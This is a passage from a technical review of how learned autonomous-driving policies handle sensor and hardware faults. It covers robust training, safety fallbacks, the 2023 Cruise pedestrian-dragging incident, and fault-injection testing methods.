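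One training method measures which kind of input receives the most attention in the network and hides it with a probability that rises to 60% and returns to zero before training ends. The resulting policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials when all inputs worked, and in 15 of 30 when images were lost. A policy trained with a randomly chosen kind of input hidden succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials even when all inputs worked. The random version also lacked a training term that spreads attention more evenly, so the choice of input may not explain the whole difference. The tests also included very few trials, only five per task.

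The number of cameras lost is a poor predictor of how much a policy's performance will drop. In *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated kitchens, losing one wrist camera can hurt a robot's performance more than losing both of the cameras that view the wider scene. On a car, the front camera probably matters most, so training should hide it more often than the average camera.

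Training also seems to largely determine how much a policy relies on a sensor. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) describes robot policies that were trained on complete depth images and then given images with as many holes as a real depth camera produces. With two of three image encoders, success rates were 14 and 27 percentage points lower than for a policy that had never used depth. With the third, the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant. A driving policy trained on perfect simulated lidar could have the same problem with real lidar.

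### Weighing sensors patch by patch

Sensor dropout treats a sensor as either present or missing. MetaBEV (2023) and UniBEV (2024) do the same. Both are perception networks that combine cameras and lidar in a shared top-down view and can still work if one of the two is missing. Tao and colleagues point out that, with this approach, if mud covers part of a lens, the system must either keep the damaged patch or discard the rest of a good image.

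Their own policy, Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion, estimates the reliability of each part of the camera image and lidar scan:

1. During training, software damages the camera image or lidar scan in one of thirteen ways. It also produces a damage map $D$ that gives each pixel a value from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed).
2. One network for the camera and one for the lidar learn to describe the scene, for example by marking which pixels are road. Each also learns a map $V$ of how unreliable its description is. On a damaged copy of a scene, the target is $\log V = \log V_{\text{clean}} + \alpha D$. For most outputs $\alpha$ is 3, so a destroyed pixel should have about 20 times its clean value.
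3. A local gate multiplies the features in each patch by $e^{-\eta \bar V}$, where $\bar V$ is the worst value in the patch and $\eta$ is a learned number.
4. A second weight divides influence between the two sensors. It depends on $s$, the 25th percentile of each sensor's map, which stays low as long as at least a quarter of the patches are reliable:

$$t_{\text{cam}} = \frac{e^{-\kappa_{\text{cam}} s_{\text{cam}}}}{e^{-\kappa_{\text{cam}} s_{\text{cam}}} + e^{-\kappa_{\text{lid}} s_{\text{lid}}}}.$$

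5. The planner turns the weighted features into four waypoints and one number that expresses how uncertain they are.

If $\eta$ were 0.1, a patch with $\bar V = 1$ would keep 90% of its strength, and one with $\bar V = 20$ would keep 14%. The numbers $\kappa$ are also learned, and a final adjustment keeps each sensor's share between 0.15 and 0.85. The damage map exists only in training, and when the car drives, the networks estimate $V$ from the sensor data, so the policy doesn't need a separate fault detector.

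This policy outscored TransFuser by 8.5 to 13.7 points in the closed-loop CARLA tests described earlier, which used a set of routes called Longest6. The table splits those driving scores into their two parts.

| Damage | Route completed: TransFuser | Route completed: Tao and colleagues | Infraction factor: TransFuser | Infraction factor: Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 84.6% | 91.2% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
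| Lidar | 88.7% | 92.5% | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Both | 77.4% | 86.8% | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The better policy therefore drove further and committed fewer or less serious infractions, but infractions still reduced its score by about half. All three gaps over TransFuser favor it, but none would pass a conventional significance test by itself, because each score comes from only three runs and the runs varied widely.

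Tao and colleagues also measured the error in the planned waypoints with the gates on and off. With about half of both inputs damaged, the median error was about 1.3 metres without gating, 0.4 metres with only the weighting between sensors, and 0.3 metres with both mechanisms. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of gating, because the planner was trained with the gates on.

The weighting works much better for lidar than for cameras. Complete signal loss reduced the lidar's share by 0.47 but the camera's by only 0.11. When damage to both sensors increased together, the average weight on the camera features went up. This is probably because the lidar's reliability values span a wider range than the camera's, which Tao and colleagues list as a limitation.

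The paper reports other limits too. A shift in the camera's colours barely changed its estimated reliability. When a whole image is lost, the map can't identify any reliable patches, so the paper recommends adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback policy. All the results come from simulation, and real faults may look different and last for different lengths of time.

### Wrong positions for other vehicles

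Some policies receive a list of nearby vehicles instead of images, so a sensor or communication fault can give them a wrong position for a vehicle. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained four simulated cars to merge cooperatively onto a motorway. An adversary network added errors to the position and speed that one car received for another. Each car's policy had a memory network that estimated which readings were wrong and what the true values were.

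The memory network reduced the average position error from 9.10 to 3.36 metres. It caught 96% of the faults and raised 37 false alarms in nearly 60,000 normal readings. Under the adversary's errors, the collision rate was 12.5%, compared with 22.9% for an ordinary policy trained with adversarial errors and 11.3% for a policy trained and tested without faults. These rates are high partly because the scenario was deliberately difficult, with varied starting speeds and strict requirements for the gaps between cars.

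Random errors, which differed from those in training, caused more collisions than the adversary's errors. The best policy from six training runs had a collision rate of 2.4% without faults, 6.8% with the adversary's errors and 10.4% with random ones. The adversary was supposed to find the worst case, but its aim was to lower the cars' total reward, which it could also do by slowing traffic. An adversary for safety training should probably be rewarded only for collisions.

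### Stored street images

A car can also use information that onboard faults cannot damage. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gave driving policies compressed Google Street View images of the road ahead, taken at 5-metre intervals over about 100 metres of the planned route. A learned gate controls how much these images affect the plan.

They tested this on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark that combines recorded drives with synthetic camera views. The stored images raised one planner's score from 44.9 to 48.6 with clean cameras, and from 21.0 to 32.8 with simulated heavy mud on the lenses. With frost, the gain was 3.5 points, about the same as with clean cameras, so the images did little to offset the frost itself.

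Wrong images did surprisingly little harm to the planner tested by Yeon and colleagues. It still scored 45.3 when they substituted images from a place 500 metres away. The planner could shift its attention to a set of learned default inputs, and a version without these defaults fell to 38.5.

Stored images can show lanes, crossings and stop signs, but not current traffic. With clean cameras, the stored images helped the planner stay on the road and make more progress, but its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.4 to 97.6 on recorded views and from 91.2 to 89.5 on synthetic ones. Some of the gain with muddy cameras may therefore come from following the road better rather than from avoiding other road users.

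### Familiar faults and the cost to healthy driving

Most of these methods were tested on faults that resemble the ones in training.

| Study | Type of test | Were the test faults in training? | Effect when everything works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated race car | Blocked sensors yes, noise no | Slightly lower final reward |
| Shikada and colleagues | Real robot arms | Yes | 15 successes in 30, against 14 |
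| Tao and colleagues | Closed-loop simulation | Same thirteen types, some more severe | No score published |
| Shi and colleagues | Simulated merging | Adversary's errors yes, random errors no | No matched comparison |
| Yeon and colleagues | Recorded and synthetic views | No | Score rises by 3.7 points |

Tao and colleagues tested with new routes and random seeds, so their policy could not have relied on memorised examples, though it may still have been familiar with the type of damage. They gave the baselines the same training data and encoders, but do not state whether the baselines also trained on damaged inputs. If they did not, part of the gap between the policy and the baselines comes from practice with damage rather than the fusion method.

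Some evidence suggests that the benefits extend to unfamiliar faults. When Liu and colleagues added mild noise that was absent from training, the policy trained with sensor dropout lost about 10% of its score, while a set of single-sensor policies with a network to choose between them lost 52%. However, in the earlier image-damage experiments, training on blur and darkness helped with little else except another kind of blur. A stricter test would reserve entire fault types, such as frozen images, for testing only.

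Even a tiny cost to healthy driving can outweigh the benefit, because sensors work nearly all the time. Suppose a sensor is faulty for a fraction $f$ of driving, and the training raises the score by $G$ during faults but lowers it by $c$ otherwise. The average score improves only if

$$fG > (1-f)\,c.$$

If $f$ is one in a thousand and $G$ is 10 points, $c$ has to be below about 0.01 points, far too small for any of these experiments to detect. (The comparison changes if driving with a fault causes much more serious crashes than the score reflects.)

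A car can keep two policies, an ordinary one for normal driving and one trained with sensor dropout that takes over when the car detects a fault. This avoids the loss of performance that dropout training causes when all sensors work, but it depends on the fault detector, and the ordinary policy keeps driving if the detector misses a fault.

### When no sensor records the hazard

As Jiang and colleagues note, training with missing cameras lets a policy continue to act, but it cannot recover what the missing views would have shown. Let $h = 1$ if there is a pedestrian behind a patch of dirt and $h = 0$ if there is not, and let $\tilde o$ be everything that the car's sensors still record. If $\tilde o$ is equally likely in both cases, then by Bayes' rule

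$$P(h=1 \mid \tilde o) = P(h=1).$$

The readings don't show whether a pedestrian is present, so a policy can't brake only when one is. It can only be more or less cautious in both cases.

In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) give policies memory so that they can infer missing information from earlier readings. A policy with memory could still account for a parked car that the camera recorded before it failed. The repair that copies older frames works for the same reason. Neither method helps with a pedestrian who steps out after the camera fails.

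Sensor dropout with imitation learning does not teach a policy the right kind of caution, because the expert it imitates had a full view. Suppose training hides the camera as the car approaches a traffic light that is red half the time. The expert stops at red and crosses at 12 m/s on green. A policy that minimises squared error averages the two speeds and enters the junction at 6 m/s, which is wrong for either colour.

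A policy that learns the expert's average response hardly slows for a rare hazard. If dirt hides a stopped car in 2% of scenes, and the expert brakes at 5 m/s² in those scenes and not in the others, the average is 0.1 m/s². Tao and colleagues' planner minimises absolute error for its waypoints, which would favour the median, and here the median is no braking. The planner's uncertainty output might rise, but the car would slow down only if another part of the system acted on it.

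Engineers can fix this in simulation by hiding the same information from the expert, provided the expert is designed to slow down when it can't see. They can also train the policy by trial and error with a penalty for collisions. As in the example with two sets of brakes, the penalty has to be large enough to make caution worthwhile when the hazard is rare. *Pictura* used rewards in this way to train the camera policy that approached blind corners slowly.

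Knowing the place can also help a policy be cautious more selectively. In one of Yeon and colleagues' examples, the stored images showed a pedestrian crossing that the car's cameras could not yet see, and the average planned speed was 18.2 km/h instead of 24.2 km/h. The images could not show whether anyone was on the crossing, but they showed that it was a likely place to meet a pedestrian.

A safe speed depends on how far the working sensors can still see. To stop within a clear distance $d$, with a delay $t_d$ before braking and a deceleration $a$, the car needs

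$$v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d.$$

If a car can see 20 metres ahead, responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop within that distance from at most about 46 km/h. With 5 metres in view, the limit is 19 km/h. These limits cover only obstacles already standing in the road, so the car has to go slower where someone could step out of the hidden area.

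## When should a damaged vehicle keep driving, and when should it stop?

Many faults call only for a lower speed, but some should end the trip. The options range from driving on as normal to stopping in the lane. In 2022, the robotaxi company Cruise set out five levels of response, which appear in an investigation report it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| Level | What still works | Response |
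|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything the car needs for driving, though a part needs service | Carry on until the end of the day |
| 2 | Driving and fallback, despite a tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and return to base |
| 3 | Enough to reach the roadside, but normal driving is at risk | Pull over |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system, with a secondary system to take over | Slow gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions before stopping |
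| 5 | None of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The levels depend on how much driving ability remains and hardly at all on the type of road. That may suit city streets with slow traffic, but on a motorway, stopping in the lane can be more dangerous than driving on with the fault.

### Stopping in the fast lane or limping to the shoulder

For each option $a$, the expected harm is roughly

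$$H(a) = p_{\text{move}}(a)\,c_{\text{move}} + p_{\text{stop}}(a)\,c_{\text{stop}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{move}}$ is the chance that the vehicle crashes before it comes to rest, and $p_{\text{stop}}$ is the chance that another vehicle hits it afterwards. The two values of $c$ are the average harm from each kind of crash.

Suppose a car gets a flat rear tyre in the fast lane of a motorway. If it stops in its lane, it will wait 20 minutes for a recovery crew. Another vehicle approaches every five seconds, so 240 will approach during the wait. If one in 20,000 fails to avoid the car, the chance of a collision is about 1.2%. These probabilities are illustrative, and the example treats all crashes as equally harmful and ignores the risk of the braking itself.

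If the car limps to the shoulder instead, it has a 0.2% chance of crashing on the way, and another vehicle has a 0.1% chance of hitting it while it waits there. The total is 0.3%, a quarter of the risk of stopping in the lane. Limping is safer as long as the chance of crashing on the way is below 1.1%. At these rates, stopping in the lane would be safer only if the crew could clear the car within about four minutes.

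A stopped car is dangerous partly because other drivers don't expect it. Exponent, the engineering firm whose analysis is part of Cruise's filing, says drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 108 km/h, a driver who takes that long to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 116 to 146 metres to stop.

The comparison also depends on the diagnosis. If the car's steering has failed, the chance of crashing on the way to the shoulder might be 5% instead of 0.2%, and the car should stop where it is. If the system can't identify the fault, it should weight the crash risk under each possible fault by that fault's probability. In this example, stopping in the lane is better if the probability of a steering failure exceeds about 19%.

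A frontage road just off the motorway may be a better place to stop than the shoulder. The *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) from Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, describes "preferred pullover" locations on such roads, where its trucks stop if they can get there. Suppose driving on with the flat tyre carries a 0.05% chance of a crash per kilometre. A further 2 km then adds 0.1%, the same as 20 minutes on the shoulder, so a truck that would wait only 20 minutes gains nothing by driving on. But a driverless truck has nobody aboard to change the tyre. If it would have to wait two hours, the shoulder risk rises to 0.6% and the extra 2 km are worthwhile.

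### Backup brakes, steering, power and computing

All of these options assume that the vehicle can still steer and brake, which in a driverless vehicle requires spare hardware on board. Waymo's robotaxis have remote staff, but Fox News reported in August that these staff only give the car information and cannot drive it.

Waymo's *Look under our trunk* (2026) compares the car's computing to two independent engines that normally share the work, with each able to take over if the other develops a fault. An undated Waymo list of backups adds a second braking system, duplicate steering motors with their own controllers and power supplies, and separate collision-avoidance systems. Aurora's trucks have redundant steering, braking, computing, communication and power. Heavy Duty Trucking also lists redundant sensing and cooling on the trucks Aurora used to launch its driverless service.

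How much a spare helps depends mostly on whether both copies can fail together. If each copy fails with probability $p$ per trip, and a fraction $\beta$ of failures have a cause that disables both, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx p^2 + \beta p.$$

Suppose each of two braking systems fails on one trip in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 10 billion. If just 1% of failures have a shared cause, such as a power fault, both fail on about one trip in 10 million, a thousand times as often. Separate power supplies therefore matter as much as the second set of brakes. Aurora considers it very unlikely that a single cause would disable both a system and its backup, but its safety report gives no figures.

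Spare hardware helps less with partial faults. A backup brake actuator that presses the same worn pads cannot restore the lost braking force, and a second computer cannot give a flat tyre more grip.

### Monitors that choose a response

A backup is useful only if something detects the fault and switches over. Aurora's fault management system keeps a checklist of tests on the truck's hardware and software. Engineers chose a response to each failed test in advance, and the system also takes into account the condition of the rest of the truck. If a tyre bursts, the system should detect the damage, check that everything else works, and pull over when it is safe.

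Some problems don't require a stop. When dirt degrades a sensor, the truck sprays it with air and washer fluid, and pulls over only if cleaning doesn't help. Aurora's *Prioritizing Safety* describes a blowout during driverless testing. The truck detected it and stopped on the shoulder, which is evidence that the response can work, but one success is little evidence of how often it would.

Other monitors compare the vehicle's measured motion with what a healthy vehicle would do. On a straight road, for example, all four wheels should cover the same distance. A simple monitor adds up the difference between the speed of wheel $i$ and the average speed of the others:

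$$D_i(t) = \int_0^t \big(v_i - \bar v_{\text{others}}\big)\,dt.$$

Over time, random noise mostly cancels out, but a persistent mismatch keeps growing. The monitor has to allow for bends, because in a 90-degree turn the outer wheels of a car travel about 2.5 metres further than the inner ones if the left and right wheels are 1.6 metres apart.

Interpreting an increase in $D_i$ is harder, because it can have different causes that call for different responses. A flat tyre has a smaller rolling radius, so its wheel turns faster. A wheel that has lost grip can spin, and a broken sensor can report the wrong speed.

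### Overriding the learned policy

A separate controller can also check the policy's commands before the vehicle carries them out. In an arrangement called Simplex, a high-performance learned policy normally drives, and a simpler controller with better-understood behaviour takes over when necessary. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, tested an early version for learned driving in the CARLA simulator. At each step:

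1. The policy outputs a command $u_0$.
2. The safety controller uses a model of the car, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, to look for later commands that would keep the car safe for the next $T$ steps.
3. If such commands exist, the car carries out $u_0$.
4. If none exist, the controller looks for a different first command that does allow a safe continuation, and substitutes it.

The policy had learned from a person driving at 8 m/s on empty roads. The test took place on a roundabout with a frictionless patch of road. If the car left its lane, it had to return within five seconds.

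Zhou and colleagues also trained the policy on the safety controller's interventions so that it could learn to recover without the controller, a simple kind of learned fallback. One version copied the interventions, and the other also adjusted the recovery to stay as close as possible to the original policy's driving.

| Driver | Average distance from lane centre | Lowest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no slippery patch | 0.27 m | 7.1 m/s |
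| Original policy | 1.7 m | 5.2 m/s |
| Original policy with safety controller | 0.81 m | 1.2 m/s |
| Retrained policy, copying interventions | 1.1 m | 2.4 m/s |
| Retrained policy, staying close to the original | 0.63 m | 5.2 m/s |

Under the original policy, the car slid out of its lane and stayed out. The safety controller brought the car back but almost stopped it, which could itself be dangerous in traffic. Under the best retrained policy, the car recovered without help and kept up its speed.

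Retraining also solved the problem of delay. The car needed a command every 0.03 seconds, but the safety controller took an average of 0.39 seconds to find one. At 8 m/s, the car would travel 3.1 metres in that time. The network took 0.0003 seconds to produce a command.

However, the policy that copied interventions had partly memorised the location of the patch. When the researchers removed the patch, that policy still steered inwards at the same place and briefly left the lane. The other retrained policy stayed in its lane, but the researchers didn't test either policy on a slippery patch anywhere else. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a policy can learn to recognise and correct skids in general.

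A safety filter intervenes more gently than a controller that takes over completely, because it changes the policy's output only as much as necessary. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, applied one to a simulated car that drifts round bends with its rear tyres at the limit of their grip. A network chooses the curvature $\kappa_{\text{RL}}$ of the path that the car should follow. Leaving out the weights, the filter then solves

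$$\min_{\kappa}\ (\kappa_0 - \kappa_{\text{RL}})^2 + \sum_i (\Delta\kappa_i)^2,$$

subject to the car's predicted motion staying within safe limits. The first term keeps the result close to the network's choice, and the second prevents sudden changes. In simulation, the complete system followed the path more accurately than a conventional planner and needed less computation. It is encouraging that a filter can work so close to the grip limit, although the car was undamaged.

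How well a filter protects a damaged car depends on its model of the car. Suppose the car from the earlier example, whose brakes have lost 40% of their force, is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary queue. A filter designed for healthy brakes would calculate a stopping distance of 23.3 metres and let the policy continue until the queue was that close. The brakes would then deliver only 2.9 m/s², and the car would hit the queue at about 34 km/h. The filter needs an up-to-date estimate of the braking force as much as the policy does, unless it uses a deliberately pessimistic one.

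### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Exponent reconstructed the sequence for Cruise, measuring times from the robotaxi's impact.

| Time | Event |
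|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres before the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h, but the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | Her body resists the car's motion, and traction control intervenes |
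| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided her if it had sent a braking command at the moment she landed in its lane. The car's response after the impact is more relevant to fallback. The collision software relied on the object's last tracked position, but the car's body hid all but the pedestrian's raised leg from its lidar, and the software placed her at the side of the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact.

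The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as an acceptable place to stop. The second movement happened because the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was, not because it failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. It responded to every object other than a vehicle as though it might be a person.

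The wheel diagnostics limited the harm through another wrong diagnosis. According to the investigators' explanation, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian Was*, the left rear wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg, and the diagnostic registered the difference in wheel speed as a failed sensor. That fault required the car to stop. Without it, the car could have continued for up to 30 metres.

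The response was also slow, with the car reaching its final stop five seconds after the traction-control event. Exponent calls the stop "immediate", but Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that Exponent itself describes the car as slowing gradually in this degraded state, which fits the recorded times.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving again. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. A short wait would have done little harm. If driving over a trapped person does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking the lane for another minute, the car should stay still unless the probability that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. The probability was far higher than that, because the car had just hit something that its own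 software treated as a possible pedestrian.

One reason to move promptly is that stranded robotaxis had blocked streets and emergency vehicles in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have influenced Cruise's design. But avoiding a blocked road is a weak reason to move immediately after hitting a person, because injuring that person further would be much worse. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, according to NHTSA's record, it could make a car pull over after a collision when the car should have stayed still.

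Cruise commissioned the investigation, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports are as favourable to the company as possible. The reports are still unusually clear evidence that a fallback can cause harm when it acts on the wrong diagnosis. After a frontal impact, the vehicle performed a manoeuvre that would have made sense after a minor side impact, and badly injured someone.

### Robust policies or redundant hardware

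Engineers disagree about how much of the response to a fault should come from the learned policy and how much from redundant hardware with a separate fallback.

One argument for backup hardware is that a policy can't brake through a failed actuator or run on a dead computer, however well it is trained. A small backup controller is also much easier to test thoroughly than a large network, and it doesn't share the network's weaknesses. Aurora applies a similar idea to normal driving by constraining its learned planner with fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights.

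The main objection is that a backup activates only when the vehicle recognises a fault. In the Cruise collision, Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so there was no failed part for a backup to replace. A brake that has lost 40% of its force without obvious signs might not trigger a backup either. Simple fallbacks can also be unsafe, as in the example of stopping in the fast lane.

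Supporters of robust policies can answer that many faults are partial, and that a policy can adjust by degrees. It can slow down a little for weak brakes or plan a wider turn when the steering is restricted, as one did in a simulated study described earlier. The planner also has the traffic and road layout information a vehicle needs to reach the shoulder. Aurora, for example, uses the same planner for normal driving and for plotting a truck's path to a safe stopping place.

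But most of the evidence for robust policies comes from simulation, often with faults that resemble those in training. These policies are also not reliably cautious. One driving model planned to travel further when dirt hid the hazard ahead. A policy that misjudges its surroundings can also misjudge whether it is safe to keep going.

A driverless vehicle needs redundant braking, steering, power and computing before it needs a robust policy, because training cannot make up for the complete loss of any of them. Robust policies are most valuable for partial faults that do not trigger a backup. A monitor independent of the policy should also be able to force a stop, and the policy, if it still works, should choose where.

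After a collision that may have involved a pedestrian, the vehicle should stay where it is until a person has checked that it is safe to move. Aurora similarly requires a remote specialist to approve a truck's return to the route if it stopped because of a fault that later cleared.

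## How is a driving policy tested against faults before deployment?

A car may drive for years before its brakes fail, so engineers can't wait for real faults to find out how a policy handles them. Instead, they use fault injection, deliberately introducing a fault in simulation or on a test vehicle and observing the response. A good test includes the car's monitors and fallback as well as its policy, because they may stop the car in time even if the policy drives badly with the fault.

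### A fault-injection campaign

A typical campaign has six steps:

1. Engineers list the faults and choose several severities for each, such as brakes with 80%, 60% or 40% of their force.
2. They choose traffic scenarios, such as following a car, overtaking or taking a sharp bend.
3. They choose onset times, such as before the trip or halfway through a bend.
4. They run each scenario without a fault.
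5. They repeat it closed-loop with the fault and the same traffic.
6. They score both runs and check whether a controller with full information about the fault could have avoided any crash.

The last check is needed because some faults make a crash unavoidable. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) used a similar check when testing driving models on unfamiliar road scenes in the CARLA simulator. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes. Nearly all of the scenes were therefore solvable, so the learned models failed because of their own limitations rather than because the scenes were impossible.

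Engineers also have to decide where to inject the fault. They can alter the sensor data, the list of detected objects, the policy's output or the simulated car itself. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) alters the output by recording the policy's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present, as if the policy had failed to detect it. Every safety system in the comparison then faces the same mistake, but the test can't show how often a real sensor fault would cause it.

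The number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve faults at four severities, in 50 scenarios with 20 onset times, require

$$12 \times 4 \times 50 \times 20 = 48{,}000$$

runs. Adding every pair of faults that begin together requires another 1,056,000.

The time per run depends on the equipment. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs on the kind of computer a car would carry, while a simulator supplies the sensor data and responds to the commands. Such a test can reveal timing problems that ordinary simulation misses, but it runs in real time. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) allows 12 minutes per run, including setup. At that rate, testing the single faults on one test rig would take 400 days, and testing the pairs would take about 24 years.

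Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write the test scenarios, and estimate that this cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per fault type. In their example, a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 fault types takes 203 hours instead of 440. The saving would be much smaller in the larger campaign above, where preparing 12 faults by hand would take 144 hours and running the tests would take 9,600.

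Engineers have to test each fault in a range of scenarios, because a fault that causes few failures in one can cause many in another. In one study, a system with learned perception and a learned planner was tested with 10% of its camera frames missing. It completed 94% of runs that involved following another vehicle, 89% of those with a sharp bend and only 55% of those that required overtaking.

### Random sampling and targeted search

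When engineers can't run every combination of faults and scenarios, they can sample at random. If they draw each combination as often as it would occur on the road, and the simulator is accurate, the share of runs that end in a crash is an unbiased estimate of the real share. But random sampling is poor at finding rare problems. If one combination in 10,000 is dangerous, 5,000 random runs have a 61% chance of including no dangerous combinations.

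Early work on learned driving relied on simple fault injection. In *AVFI* (2018), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues described a tool that corrupted sensor data, caused hardware errors, delayed messages and added noise to a driving network's weights. They used the CARLA simulator to test a network trained by imitation. Traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly as they delayed the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds.

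A year later, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced DriveFI, which searches for dangerous faults instead of sampling them. It relies on a safety margin

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}},$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is its stopping distance. The search works as follows:

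1. The simulator runs a scenario without faults and records the system's variables at every moment.
2. DriveFI takes a candidate fault $f$, such as a throttle command stuck at its maximum, and sets that variable to its faulty value in a Bayesian network. This is a model of how likely each variable's values are, given the variables that influence it.
3. The network predicts the car's motion one step later, and DriveFI recalculates the margin.
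4. DriveFI keeps the fault if the margin was positive before it and is zero or negative afterwards:

$$F_{\text{crit}} = \{ f : \delta > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \hat\delta_{\text{do}(f)} \le 0 \}.$$

5. The simulator runs only the faults that DriveFI kept.

In one example, another car cuts in on a motorway and reduces the margin from 20 metres to 2. If the throttle command then jumps from 0.2 to 0.6, the margin becomes negative and the cars collide. The same fault a few seconds earlier might have been harmless.

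Jha and colleagues had 98,400 candidate faults, which would have taken 615 days to simulate. Their tool, DriveFI, selected 561 of them in under four hours, and 460 of those caused a hazard when simulated. Simulating the 561 would take about 84 hours at nine minutes per run, the rate implied by the 615-day figure, so selection and simulation together would take less than four days.

DriveFI's comparison with random testing is less convincing. Over several weeks, 5,000 random injections caused no hazards. But at least 460 of the 98,400 candidate faults were dangerous, so 5,000 random draws from that list should have included about 23 of them. The random tests probably used a milder mix of faults, including single flipped bits in the processor, which would explain part of DriveFI's advantage.

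DriveFI would also need a change before it could search for weak brakes, because it calculates stopping distance from a fixed deceleration. The car in the earlier example stops from 25 m/s in 39 metres, or in 78 metres with half its braking force. With 50 metres of clear road, the weak brakes reduce the margin from 11 metres to −28 metres. A search that used the deceleration of healthy brakes would still calculate a margin of 11 metres and discard the fault.

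Newer tools search for faults inside the neural network. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Radiation or low voltage can flip bits in the memory that stores the network's weights, and common error correction can't repair two flips in the same block. A modern system of this kind has over 53 billion possible pairs of such flips.

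The method ranks the weights by their influence on the planned path, measured as $(g\,w)^2$ for a weight $w$ with gradient $g$. It then tries flipping individual bits in the top 100 weights and keeps the flips that change the path most in a chosen direction, such as towards faster driving. In simulation, the flips take effect at a dangerous moment, for example when the car is close to the vehicle ahead and catching up. The table gives the share of 400 runs with each kind of hazard.

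| Bits flipped | When | Following too closely | Leaving the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% |
| Selected | Random | 31% | 68% |
| Selected | At a dangerous moment | 42% | 76% |

The choice of bits mattered much more than the timing. But the table probably understates the importance of timing, because the "random" times all fell within a period when the car was already moving fast and close to another vehicle.

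Another option is to train a network to choose the faults, as Shi and colleagues did for their merging cars. In one case, the network made a car ahead appear further back and slower than it was. The car that received this false reading braked, which forced two others to brake as well.

A targeted search finds weaknesses but doesn't measure how often they would cause a hazard. The 42% figure applies to bits selected for doing harm, while random flips caused the same hazard in only two of 400 runs. Engineers therefore need a targeted search to find faults worth fixing and a random sample of faults to estimate the remaining risk.

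### Measuring the response

No single measure covers everything that can go wrong, but five are particularly useful.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate given a fault | Runs with a collision, divided by runs in which the fault was active | Needs many runs |
| Performance retained | Score with the fault, divided by the score on the same route without it | Can favour a poor driver |
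| Time to detection | Time from the fault's onset to the first correct alarm | Ignores false alarms |
| Lane deviation | Largest sideways distance from the intended path | Ignores other traffic |
| Safe-stop success | Share of runs needing a stop in which the car stops in an acceptable place without a collision | Depends on what counts as acceptable |

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) inserted errors between a simulated car's perception and its controller. The car had to cross a junction through a gap in the traffic. Its controller used hand-written rules, so the results measure how dangerous each error was for that controller, not for a learned policy. The table shows how much each error multiplied the odds of a collision, which were about 1 in 80 without an inserted error.

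| Perception error | Odds of a collision multiplied by |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.2 |
| A whole region is hidden | 4.9 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.5 |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.2 |
| Information arrives 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.8 |
| Distances are too long or too short | 1.5 (not significant) |

These numbers probably understate the danger. In half of the test conditions, the software chose at random, once per run, whether to inject the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. Runs without the error still counted as runs with an injected error. The probabilities average 18%, so about four-fifths of the runs in those conditions had no error. An estimate of the collision rate when a fault occurs should exclude these runs.

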